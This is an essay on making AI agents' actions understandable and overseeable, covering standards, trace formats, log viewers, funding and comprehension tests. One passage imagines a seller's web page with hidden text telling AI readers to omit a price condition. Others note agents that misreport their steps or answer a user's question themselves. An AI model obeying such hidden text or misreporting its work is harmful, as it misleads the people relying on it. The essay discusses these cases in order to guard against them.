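Contract terms are the most respectable way for an agent developer to avoid its duties. They can make the customer responsible for monitoring the agent and reviewing its results, and a school that buys a standard product can't negotiate them. The Omnibus makes better use of contracts by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models and tools to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Either side can be fined for neglecting this. Suppliers of free, open-source components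 are exempt, except when the component is a general-purpose model. Extending the requirement to ordinary agents would help an agent developer get usable information from a much larger model developer.

Companies should remain free to decide among themselves who ultimately pays, but the school's claim against the agent developer should remain valid regardless of the terms of service.

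## Setting the task of standards bodies

The draft duties would require an agent developer to keep a record of each run and report every step the agent skipped. Two honest developers could read those words differently. One might save the aquarium's whole price list and count a step as skipped whenever the agent left a relevant page unopened. The other might save a screenshot and count only the steps the teacher had asked for. A school couldn't compare their products, and an investigator would need different software for each. Standards bodies deal with this kind of problem by getting competitors to agree on one written specification.

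### What a standard settles well, and what it settles badly

A standard works best where having a shared answer matters more than which answer it is. The trace format is a clear case. Suppose 30 agents store their traces in 30 different formats, and five organisations each write a program to read them all. The programs would need 150 converters, one for each pairing of agent and program. With a common format, each agent needs one exporter and each program needs one importer, for a total of 35.

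Defining vocabulary is another task for standards bodies. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues distinguished "None found" from "None", which they used only for features they had confirmed were absent. With definitions like these, a second person reviewing the entries found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields. That figure is encouraging, even though people are more likely to agree when they review an existing answer than when they start from scratch. An agent's report needs the same distinction, because "No non-resident price" could mean that the aquarium charges everyone the same or that the agent never looked.

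A standard can also set the minimum content of a record. Raza and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet", a standardised record meant to serve several purposes. For an agent that buys things, the minimum should cover everything in the draft duties, plus the conditions attached to the chosen option and each approval prompt exactly as the user saw it. Without the prompt, nobody can tell later what the user agreed to. Standards can also describe how to test an interface, including how to choose runs, participants and questions, while leaving the pass mark to a regulator or buyer.

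Standards should not specify layout, wording or the amount of detail, because the right choice depends on the reader and changes with the product. A rule requiring Claude Code's old list of file names would have been wrong for most people within a year or so, but a ban on the list would have been wrong for the user with a screen reader.

### IEEE 7001's levels for ordinary users

IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the most direct attempt to make transparency measurable. It covers robots and software, and it sets separate levels from 0 to 5 for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard and explains that each level is a yes-or-no test of whether the system demonstrably has a given property. The standard doesn't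 prescribe how to achieve that property.

*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the levels for users who aren't experts. The last column of the table applies them to a booking agent with a chat box, like those sold in 2026.

| Level | Requirement for users | A booking agent today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | Any agent with a help page does better |
| 1 | Accessible information about the general principles of operation, with scenarios | Ordinary help pages are enough |
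| 2 | Interactive training material | A guided practice booking would count; many products have nothing so formal |
| 3 | A function that gives a brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity | The teacher can type "Why did you choose that price?" |
| 4 | A function that gives such an explanation for a given situation | The teacher can type "What would you do if child tickets had sold out?" |
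| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A live list of steps is continuous, but it rarely adapts to the reader |

As the levels are worded, almost any agent with a chat box reaches level 4. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that levels 3 and 4 went beyond the state of the art in robotics, and the working group set them there to stretch designers. Language models have since made it trivial to produce an answer to "why did you do that?", so the scale no longer separates good products from bad ones.

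The standard's definition of transparency is harder to satisfy because it requires information to be truthful and relevant to the causes of what the system did. Models' explanations often omit what influenced their behavior, so an assessor following the definition couldn't award level 3 without checking the agent's answers against its log. An assessor can fairly and confidently place today's booking agent at level 1, but at level 3 or 4 only if somebody has done that checking.

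Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) consider existing standards too high-level on explanations. Their paper, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, would make the check explicit by recording how reliable a system's explanations are and what its developer did to make them reliable. A developer can generate explanations from a log of what the system did, or vary the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a tester could tell the booking agent that the pupils live in another state and see whether it picks a different price. The scoresheet also lists contrastive questions, which IEEE 7001 doesn't cover, such as why the agent chose one price rather than another.

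None of this would have helped the teacher much, because levels 3 and 4 supply explanations on request and the teacher had no reason to ask for one. The residency condition would appear on the screen unprompted only at level 5.

The draft levels for robots served investigators better. Level 2 for investigators required a time-stamped record of inputs, commands and outputs. Level 3 added high-level decisions and a standard log format, level 4 added the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 added tools for visualising the log. These tools resemble the flowcharts and path maps that helped ordinary people judge an agent's work, but the drafters intended them for experts.

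A company can also claim compliance with very little effort. According to Winfield and colleagues, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a user manual would be enough. They warn that a bare claim of compliance would mislead, and say that a company should report its level for every audience. Buyers should insist on seeing those levels, since an agent that keeps no log could still comply with IEEE 7001.

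### What designers made of it

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered, 30 agreed that designing for transparency was important and 23 found it difficult. The researchers showed each interviewee one of the standard's levels 1 to 3 and one of its scenarios, either a video site's moderation or a lender's credit scores. Four interviewees thought the level was appropriate, 11 thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not think it was appropriate.

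Most of them understood the levels but couldn't tell what to build. One asked how granular to be. Another tried to judge whether a product met level 1 and gave up, because the requirement doesn't specify who the users are, what they need to know or how they would best understand it.

These interviews took place in late 2021, shortly before IEEE published the standard. More than half of the interviewees worked at start-ups and small businesses, many of them in France, and their systems were not agents. The more durable finding is that 18 of the 22 used no standards at all when designing what users see. Ten either didn't know what an official standard was or named the EU's privacy law as an example. Several relied instead on in-house guidelines or advice from usability consultants. A standard for comprehension interfaces will therefore reach designers mostly through a buyer's contract, a regulator's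 demand or a design guide based on it.

Interviewees' confusion about how much detail to show is partly unavoidable, because a standard that covers both toy robots and credit scores can't specify how many lines each should display. But a standard for agents could be far more specific about content. For example, it could require an agent to show the type of ticket and any condition on its price before a purchase, without a general rule for how detailed explanations should be.

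### The formal efforts in late 2026

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 12792 in 2025. It classifies the information that different people may need about an AI system. They also issued TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification, which has less standing than a full standard. TS 6254 sets out goals for explanations for users, developers, auditors, regulators and others, and describes methods of producing them. Both documents can help a team decide what to tell a user, but neither is a test of whether the user has understood.

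European bodies are writing the standards with the most legal weight. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards that companies will be able to use to show that they meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the May 2026 draft of the part on logging, prEN 18229-1. Its headings include events that help people analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help a deployer monitor the system. A silent change of model would be an obvious candidate for the log, but no heading concerns what a user sees.

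That draft builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes it as a set of common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The international draft is the closest the formal bodies have come to a common trace format. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. CEN-CENELEC lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

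The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, comes closest to covering what users see on screen. The table of contents of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings on helping overseers interpret outputs, testing for automation bias, and letting people override or reverse what the system did. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review afterwards, much as the research on agents does. The only heading that names an interface applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. If the clause on automation bias ends up requiring tests with real overseers, it will help users more than the whole logging standard, at least for high-risk systems, but neither standard covers a booking agent.

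Transparency is no longer in the title of Part 3. *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), listed by the Serbian institute ISS in March 2026, gave the part's scope as "transparency and human oversight". The August draft is called "Human oversight", and none of its headings contains the word transparency. The committee may have a good reason for moving the subject elsewhere, but anyone who wants users to be able to interpret what they see should find out where it went.

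None of the European titles mentions agents, though logging matters more for them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis from April, concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. It advises providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. If that inventory had a standard form, a plain-language version would also tell users what the agent can access and affect.

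In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative specifically for agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The aims include public trust, but the announcement does not address what users see or understand. The work on identity could help users indirectly, by making it possible to log reliably which agent acted and on whose authority.

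### One ticket purchase, message by message

Industry groups have moved faster than the formal bodies, and their protocols already shape what an agent can show. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way for agents to use outside tools. In December 2025 the company gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation. The protocol's maintainers kept control of its technical direction.

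Suppose the aquarium offers a ticket-buying tool through this protocol. The example below is invented, but the fields are real.

| Field | What it contains | What the interface could tell the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | buy_tickets | The agent wants to buy tickets |
| Tool description, which the aquarium's server sends beforehand | "Resident tickets require proof of a state address" | This price has a condition |
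| Arguments | 50 child_resident, 6 adult_resident | These are residents' tickets |
| Hints about the tool | Not read-only; not destructive | The agent will change something |
| Result | Order number, total, no error | The purchase went through |

The second and third rows, which come before any money moves, contain everything the teacher needed. Although the protocol doesn't require it, an agent developer could use those rows to build a decent prompt without any access to the model's reasoning: "Buy 56 residents' tickets? The aquarium asks for proof of a state address."

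The messages have no standard field for the agent's reason, the alternatives it saw, or the prompt that the teacher approved. The hints are also limited. A tool counts as "destructive" if it may delete or overwrite things, but not if it only adds them. A non-refundable purchase only adds an order, so the aquarium could honestly label it non-destructive. No hint covers "costs money" or "can't be undone", the distinctions a good approval prompt depends on. Under the protocol, software should also distrust hints from servers it has no reason to trust, since a dishonest seller could write anything.

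The consent rules in the November 2025 specification are weaker than its overview suggests. The overview states that applications must get a user's explicit consent before using any tool, but this "must" is in lower case. The specification follows a convention, used by internet engineers since 1997, in which only words in capitals have a defined force: MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks one that a developer may depart from for good reason. The detailed rules on tools state that applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one, ask for confirmation, and show the inputs before sending them. An agent that bought the tickets without asking could therefore still claim to conform. The specification also states that the protocol can't enforce its principles.

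It would be better for standards bodies to make a few kinds of information compulsory than to turn every SHOULD into a MUST. The new rules would be that software MUST keep the arguments and result of each tool call and be able to show them to the user, and that a tool MUST declare whether its action costs money and whether anyone can reverse it. Developers would still be free to decide how often to interrupt users. If every SHOULD became a MUST, users would face a prompt for each tool call and stop reading the prompts.

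The protocol also covers only the traffic between an agent and its tools, not the record of a whole run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has been drafting common names for agents' model and tool calls. Its 2025 drafts made it optional to record the contents of prompts and tool calls. That is sensible for privacy, but a log that follows the drafts might record that the agent bought something without recording what it bought.

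### When one agent hires another

Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, lets agents pass work to each other. It makes the school's problem worse because, by design, the agent that takes on the work doesn't have to reveal its plans, reasoning or tools. If the booking agent hands the purchase to a ticket seller's agent, the two exchange messages, the task's status and the finished product. The seller's agent can return 56 tickets and the status "completed" without reporting to the school's side that it saw two prices.

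Companies won't connect their agents if doing so exposes their methods or customer data. But a list of a ticket's conditions isn't a trade secret, and the protocol could carry one without revealing anything else.

Agent2Agent does have a status for tasks that need more input, which the seller's agent could use to ask whether the pupils are state residents. But the question would go to the booking agent, and nothing guarantees that the booking agent would pass it on to the teacher rather than answer "yes" itself. A useful standard would therefore mark some questions as requiring an answer from a person, and record who answered them.

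### Who is in the room

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. The group is not neutral, and one can't tell from a headcount whose arguments won. But the concern has also reached the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman describes a case in which the complainant had questioned the European Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee.

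Outsiders have trouble following the work even when nobody is trying to exclude them. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, explains that projects are confidential while under way and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The public can comment only once a draft reaches the enquiry stage. For the oversight draft, the German comment period ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, and DIN sold the text from €105.20. A teachers' union or a disability charity would have had two months, much of it in the holidays, to buy the draft, understand it and reply. IEEE, by contrast, lists IEEE 7001 among its free standards (IEEE, 2022).

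Trade unions do take part in standardisation, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gives readers a progress report on the drafts and a table matching each to the AI Act's requirements. Industry protocols are less open. Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol online, but in 2025 all eight seats on Agent2Agent's steering committee belonged to technology companies: Amazon, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. These companies know a great deal about connecting software but have little commercial reason to devote a meeting to whether a teacher understands a status message.

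But replacing companies with academics wouldn't be enough. Of the 13 people who described the draft of IEEE 7001, nine worked at universities and four at companies. They were more ambitious than an industry committee would probably have been, but working designers found their levels of transparency hard to apply. Both kinds of committee lack people who design screens and people who have to read them.

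The other serious objection is that standards bodies are slow. IEEE authorised work on 7001 in December 2016, approved the standard five years later and published it in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The Model Context Protocol went through four dated versions in its first 13 months or so. That speed has a drawback too, since developers who built to an early version had to keep rebuilding. A five-year process can't keep up with interfaces that change every few weeks, but it could keep up with the minimum content of a record, because in 2031 a teacher will still need to know the condition attached to a price, whatever the screen looks like.

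### Instructions for a committee

The evidence supports a limited task for standards bodies, which should not prescribe a layout. Protocol groups should write the trace format, because they already control the messages and can revise the format quickly. They should add fields for cost, reversibility, conditions, the alternatives the agent saw, and the approval prompt as the user saw it. Formal bodies should define the minimum content and the test method, because these change slowly and legitimacy matters more for them than speed.

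A regulator or large buyer that pays for a standard, or promises to rely on it, can fund seats on the committee for designers, consumer groups and disabled users, including their time and travel. It can also require the committee to make its draft free to read, and ask it to test the text on people before the public enquiry. The 22 interviews that exposed the vagueness of IEEE 7001 took 30 to 45 minutes each, or at most 17 hours in total, which is very little time compared with a five-year project.

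To guard against a weak compromise, the committee should write each requirement so that a specific product could fail it. Every agent on sale would meet the requirement "The agent provides meaningful information about its actions." But any agent that logged only the aquarium's total would have failed the requirement "The record contains each condition that the seller attached to the chosen price."

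## Giving independent designers access and money

If the booking agent's log recorded the condition attached to every price, somebody other than the agent's developer could build the teacher's screen. A small firm that works only with schools could put residency rules, group sizes and cancellation terms at the top, because those are what spoil school trips. It would need access to the log and a source of income.

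Independent designers have an advantage over the agent's developer because they lose nothing when a display shows that the agent was slow or skipped a step. They can also serve people whom the developer treats as exceptions. When Cherny defended Claude Code's shorter display, he said he wanted "great defaults for the majority of users" and a product that everyone else could customise. That policy is sensible for a company with many users, but most teachers can't write software, so somebody has to customise the product for them.

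Reviewers could also compare several displays of the same run. If one lists the residents' price and another shows only the total, a reviewer can spot the omission without running the agent again. But outsiders can't display data that the agent's software never saved or that the company won't release.

### A research prototype with its own agent

Universities can avoid the access problem by building the agent as well as the display. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for researchers, from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The researcher picks one, edits it like a bulleted list and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. Each step's results, such as a list of papers, appear in a side panel, where the researcher can delete irrelevant papers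 and add missing ones before rerunning the later steps.

Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same agent behind it. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat window. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. With Cocoa, people spent less of the session inspecting output (34%, against 54% with chat) and more correcting it (15%, against 3%). Correcting output requires reading at least some of it, but the study didn't test whether participants understood what the agent had done.

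Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. Three wanted to see more of the material each step drew on, and another couldn't tell whether the agent was using context from other plans. The agent was using it, but Cocoa didn't show this. So a designer with no product to sell can still leave out information users want.

Cocoa's agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and searches a public database of papers, so the team didn't need logs from another company's product. The path maps of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are also a university prototype. Prototypes like these are good for finding out what helps people, but a school that has already bought a booking agent can't use them. Researchers at a large developer could connect a prototype to the real product more easily, but the company would decide whether it reached users.

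### Free viewers for coding agents

Coding agents give outsiders more to work with because many save logs on the user's computer. Claude Code, for example, stores each session as a JSONL file, in which every line is a separate record that other software can read.

The programmer Simon Willison released a viewer for these files on Christmas Day 2025. In *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* (Willison, 2025), he calls it a better interface for understanding what Claude Code has done than Claude Code itself. It turns a session into web pages, with a summary followed by the full details. Willison wanted it because his conversations with the agent had become the main record of why he built things the way he did. Claude wrote almost all of the viewer, which suggests that displays like this have become cheap to make.

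*claude-devtools* (matt1398, 2026) is a log viewer made in direct response to Claude Code's shorter display. Where Claude Code shows "Read 3 files", the viewer uses the local log to show each file's path and contents. It also shows the exact text the agent changed and the work of each helper agent, and can alert the user when the agent opens a file that usually holds passwords. More than 3,200 people had starred the project on GitHub by late April 2026, which shows interest but not whether the viewer helped anyone understand their agent better.

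Independent designers advertise too. matt1398 describes Claude Code's verbose mode as the only workaround and says it produces thousands of lines of noise, but doesn't mention the changes Anthropic made to the mode in February.

Other tools use the same logs for different purposes. *Claude-replay* (es617) plays a session back step by step, mainly for showing it to other people. *peek* analyses past sessions from Claude Code, Codex and the coding agent pi, and breaks down what filled the model's input and what it cost. It labels its estimates and the part that the logs don't cover, which is good practice for any display.

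A teacher would get little from any of these viewers, because programmers made them for other programmers. Commercial monitoring products such as LangSmith would suit a teacher even less, because they are made for companies that build agents and help engineers find out why a run failed or cost too much. A company that buys one can still show its own customers only the total.

### What a viewer can't recover

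According to its description, claude-devtools makes Claude's reasoning "fully visible", but the viewer can show only the reasoning that the log still contains. An outside display is therefore most useful when a company shortens what appears on screen but leaves the log unchanged.

Anthropic has made changes of that kind more than once. According to its release notes, one version of Claude Code changed the overview of running agents to show headlines from a classifier, a program that sorts and labels text, instead of the raw text of tool calls. A log viewer could still show the raw text as long as the log contained it.

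Logs can also disappear. *Working With Claude Code Transcripts* reports that Claude Code apparently deletes its local transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes a setting. If a booking agent did the same, a school that planned its trip six weeks ahead would find out about the surcharge after the agent had deleted the log. An outside viewer could keep its own copy, but only if someone had installed it before the trip.

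### What designers need from agent developers

Four conditions would let an outsider build a display that lasts:

1. The agent produces a complete trace that other software can read.
2. The terms of service let users open the trace with any tool they choose.
3. The format has public documentation and stays stable.
4. The agent developer announces changes early enough for designers to adapt.

Claude Code on the web fails most of these tests, although the version that runs on the user's own computer does fairly well. Web sessions run on Anthropic's machines, so there was no local file for Willison's viewer to open. He had Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, examine Claude Code's software and work out the private interface it uses to fetch sessions. "I hope it continues to work," he wrote. Software companies' terms often forbid such reverse engineering, so a firm would be unwise to build a business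 on it.

| Condition | Claude Code on the user's computer | Claude Code on the web | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable trace | Yes, but with gaps, and for 30 days by default | Only through a private interface | Yes, with gaps |
| Permission | Users open files on their own disk; a written promise would be safer | Doubtful for tools that rely on reverse engineering | As for Claude Code's local files |
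| Stable format | Anthropic can change it in any release | Anthropic can close the interface at any time | OpenAI can change it, but publishes the agent's code, which helps designers to adapt |
| Notice of changes | A public changelog, as each version comes out | None that a user of a private interface could rely on | Changes to the published code |

Anthropic's changelog is useful, but a designer who learns of a change on the day of release has a broken viewer until they fix it. Giving thirty days' notice would take Anthropic very little effort. Consumer agents that run entirely on a company's own servers, such as ChatGPT Agent, pose the same difficulty as Claude Code on the web, and ordinary users are more likely to use them than a programming tool.

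These conditions are enough for reviewing a finished run, but the teacher needed to know about residency before the purchase. To help in time, an outside display would have to read the trace live and hold an action until the user answers. Claude Code already lets users attach scripts that can block a tool call. A booking agent could offer the same feature for payments.

### Middleware for social media

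In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed a similar arrangement for social media. The group wanted to weaken large platforms' control over what people see by letting users choose an outside company to rank and filter their feeds. It called this outside layer middleware.

Daphne Keller, a legal scholar who liked the idea of middleware, described its problems in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2021. Reviewing posts is expensive because software misjudges context, and people who know the language and the politics have to correct it. Several middleware companies would each have to do much of the same work. A user's feed also contains posts from friends who never agreed to share them with another company. It was also unclear how these companies would make money.

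Cost is a smaller problem for agent interfaces. One programmer, with an agent's help, can build a viewer that shows one school's bookings, because it doesn't have to evaluate millions of strangers' posts. The cost rises if the viewer uses a paid AI model to explain every run, or has to support the changing formats of 30 different agents. A common trace format would reduce the second expense but not the first.

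Outsiders without stable access may have to withdraw their products, as has also happened on social media. Block Party, a service that filtered harassment on Twitter, suspended its Twitter product in 2023 after Twitter changed its terms for selling access to its data. A school that relied on an outside display of its booking agent could lose that display just as suddenly, so the agent developer's own display has to be good enough for the school to use alone.

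### Other people's data in the log

Keller's privacy objection is at least as serious for agents. The inbox agent's log could contain the landlord's letters and a school's note about a child. *sharing claude code sessions* points out that Claude Code's logs include the full contents of the files it reads. Somebody who shares a session to show off a clever instruction could accidentally publish a customer list. Willison's viewer, *claude-code-transcripts*, can upload a transcript to GitHub and produce a link to it with one extra option, according to its instructions.

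Access to a hosted agent also creates a security problem. Willison's tool fetches web sessions on a Mac by taking the user's login token from the computer's password store. He explains this, and anyone can read his code. But a malicious tool could take the same token and do much more than read sessions. Bank customers who gave outside agents their passwords took a similar risk.

Tessl's *transcript-saver* page lists an add-on that runs Willison's tool from inside Claude Code. An automated security check rates the add-on "Critical" and advises against installing it without reviewing it. That advice is reasonable for any program that can read everything an agent has read, though the rating doesn't prove that the add-on has a flaw.

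A viewer can also let one person monitor another's use of an agent. *Claude Viewer* (maxturazzini) shows an administrator the Claude Code conversations of every user on a computer, updated each time the page loads. An employer may need this access after an incident. But staff who know that a manager can read every exchange may use the agent less openly and stop asking it basic questions.

The simplest safeguard is to keep the log where it is. The standalone version of claude-devtools makes no outgoing network connections, and its instructions explain how to run it with the network switched off and read-only access to the logs. These limits protect users better than a privacy policy does, because users can verify them.

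When the log is on the agent developer's servers, it can't be processed locally, so the developer should give each outside tool a separate key that can only read one user's traces and that the user can cancel. European payment rules already require something similar of banks, which must give licensed companies access to a customer's account if the customer consents. The export should leave out passwords and let users choose between the full text and a bare list of steps. With the list, a school could share that the agent opened a parent's letter without sharing the letter itself.

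An outside tool that uses AI to explain a run should also show the seller's own words beside the explanation. The aquarium's page could contain hidden text telling any AI reader not to mention the residency condition, and the tool might follow that instruction just as the agent might. Seeing the seller's words would give the teacher a way to notice the omission.

### A warning from accessibility overlays

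An accessibility overlay is a plug-in that adjusts a website while someone is visiting it, so that disabled people can use the site without its owner rebuilding it. AccessiBe sold one called accessWidget, most often for $490 a year, and claimed that a single line of code would make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, within 48 hours.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this was false or unsupported. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a screen reader on one site with the plug-in would have described a picture of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". On another site, it would have read a 20% down payment in a mortgage calculator as the word "text". accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked. The company had also paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including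 $1,900 for one.

In April 2025, the FTC approved a final order that required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website comply. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

The company was independent of the websites it altered, but its income came from their owners. An owner who feared a lawsuit could buy apparent compliance without finding out whether a blind customer could order dinner. Web agencies that resold the plug-in got a 20% discount, which they could keep as commission. Blind people had objected for years, but they weren't the company's customers. *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (Roselli, 2025) lists a 2021 Forbes report that the largest American advocacy group for blind people had banned accessiBe from its national convention.

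The overlay also had to guess any information missing from the website's code. If a restaurant hadn't labelled a photo, the plug-in's AI supplied a label. A viewer that inferred an agent's assumptions from an incomplete log would have the same weakness. If it wrongly reported that the agent had compared all available prices, the mistake would be much harder to catch than a steak described as bread.

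According to the FTC's summary (2025), one firm that commented on the case warned that such products can add barriers and delay better fixes. Agent developers could likewise use independent displays as an excuse to leave their own displays poor. Independent displays should therefore supplement the agent developer's duty without replacing any of it.

### Who could pay

Most of the viewers for coding agents are free, and their makers' main reward seems to be a tool they wanted anyway. That works for programmers, but a display for teachers needs people who will talk to teachers, test the wording and answer the phone when something breaks. Suppose a firm with two employees needs $300,000 a year.

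| Source of money | What it takes to raise $300,000 a year | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | One or two large grants | A new prototype wins more recognition than repairs to an old one |
| Sponsors at $10 a month | 2,500 sponsors | The designer works for existing followers, who are mostly programmers |
| Subscriptions at $3 a month | 8,334 users | Users may renew because a display reassures them, whether or not it informs them |
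| Organisations at $490 a year | 613 schools or firms | The buyer may want paperwork for a regulator, or a way to watch its staff |
| A levy on agent developers of 10 cents per user per year | Agents with 3 million users | Developers may press the fund to support displays that flatter them |

Two of these prices are real, and the other two are assumptions. In *claude-code-transcripts 0.5* (Willison, 2025), Willison invites readers to sponsor his work for $10 a month, and accessiBe charged $490 for its standard plan. Willison's sponsors get a monthly briefing on language models in return, so they aren't really paying for the viewer.

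Grants suit experiments like Cocoa, but they are a poor way to fund a display that schools depend on, because the money usually ends before the agent stops changing. A funder that wants a lasting tool should pay for maintenance from the start and accept that this work won't produce many papers.

Subscriptions would mostly reach users who can recognise a good display, and those probably aren't the users who most need one.

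A levy could avoid this problem by making the displays free for everyone. Ten cents a year would hardly affect the price of an agent. The difficulty is deciding who gets the money. If agent developers choose the recipients, designers will learn not to embarrass them. A separate fund in which users' representatives hold a majority would be safer, and it should pay for several competing displays of the same agent so that no single designer becomes the official one. The levy should exempt small developers, because collecting it from them could cost more than it raises.

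A levy also needs a law, which could take years. Buyers can act sooner and, unlike grant-makers and subscribers, they have a contract with the agent developer. A few hundred schools could jointly hire a designer if each contributed about what it would pay for an accessibility plug-in, and they could refuse to buy any booking agent whose log that designer couldn't read. To avoid repeating the accessiBe case, the schools should have teachers, not the finance office, decide whether to renew the designer's contract.

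## Testing whether users understand, and enforcing the result

People can like a display and still misunderstand the agent, so teachers' impressions are an unreliable basis for deciding whether to renew a display designer's contract. A regulator judging an agent developer's own display has the same problem. Both need a test that a product can fail and a consequence for failing it.

### A test for the booking agent

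The steps below use the school trip, but a tester could adapt them to an inbox agent or a hiring tool.

1. Write down the questions, the correct answers, the number of participants and the pass mark before testing anyone.
2. Recruit people who would really use the product. Here that means teachers who organise trips, including some who use screen readers, and nobody who works for the developer.
3. Build a copy of an aquarium's website that shows the residents' price first and puts the non-residents' price behind a link. The site's own records will show which pages the agent opened and which tickets it chose.
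4. Give each teacher a folder about the trip. In half of the folders, nine of the 50 pupils live in a neighbouring state. In the other half, everyone is a resident.
5. Ask the teachers to get the tickets, using the normal interface with its default settings. Don't ask them to look for mistakes or tell them where to look.
6. Record whether they buy, stop or ask a question. Then close the screen and ask what happened, what the agent assumed and what they would do next.
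7. Reopen the screen and ask directly which price the agent used and who qualifies for it.
8. Have two people mark the answers separately, without knowing which display each teacher saw.

Closing the screen before asking questions tests whether users noticed a condition, not just whether they can find it when asked. *AgentGUI* tested whether participants could find information. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run with the display open, after guidance on where to look. With the new display they got 93% right and took 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with the standard one. That is a good test of a display for investigators, but a buyer also needs to know what people notice without being asked.

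The folders in which everyone is a resident supply the correct runs that the flowchart study lacked, so a teacher who refuses every purchase will be wrong half the time. Reporting results for correct and incorrect runs separately also shows whether people catch the agent's mistakes, which a combined average can hide. This happened in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people judged correct and incorrect answers from a web-browsing agent, and their accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one. Working back from the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new display. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

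Using the website's records as the answer key protects the test from errors in the agent's own account. In an earlier part of the same research, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket held only two.

Open questions take longer to mark than multiple-choice ones, but their answers are harder to guess. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) used one multiple-choice question for each of ten real coding runs, and showed each participant five runs in a new display and five in the ordinary log. This format is quick and makes comparison easy, but with four options, a quarter of the people who don't know the answer will guess it correctly, so a score of 80% can mean that only about 73% knew. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) instead asked people to explain what the agent did and why, then coded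 their answers for things like steps, mechanisms and where the agent went wrong. For the school trip, a marker should give credit for "it used the residents' price" and none for a fluent description of the search.

The spreadsheet study was right to collect its explanations after each task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that thinking aloud during a task may make people put in more mental effort than they normally would. It also warns against asking participants to predict the AI's decisions, because that forces them to study an explanation they might otherwise ignore.

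A test can also be too easy. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged answers correctly in 17 of 18 cases with a raw reasoning trace, 16 of 18 with one new display, and 17 of 18 with another. The researchers attribute the high scores to easy questions with clear answers. A simple safeguard is to try the test first with a screen that shows only the total. If most teachers pass with that screen, the questions don't measure what they learn from the display.

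### Why good ratings are weak evidence

Asking people whether they understand would be much cheaper than testing them, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people usually overrate their understanding. In its survey of software practitioners, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, and fewer than 1% said they didn't understand it at all.

Ratings can even favour explanations that mislead people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated whether an explanation helped them see how an AI had reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they judged the AI's answer correct 87% of the time, but their judgments were right only 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, their judgments were right 67% of the time. According to the study, an unhelpful trace may simply make people doubt the answer, so this result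 doesn't mean that bad explanations are better. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model had generated independently of the original reasoning.

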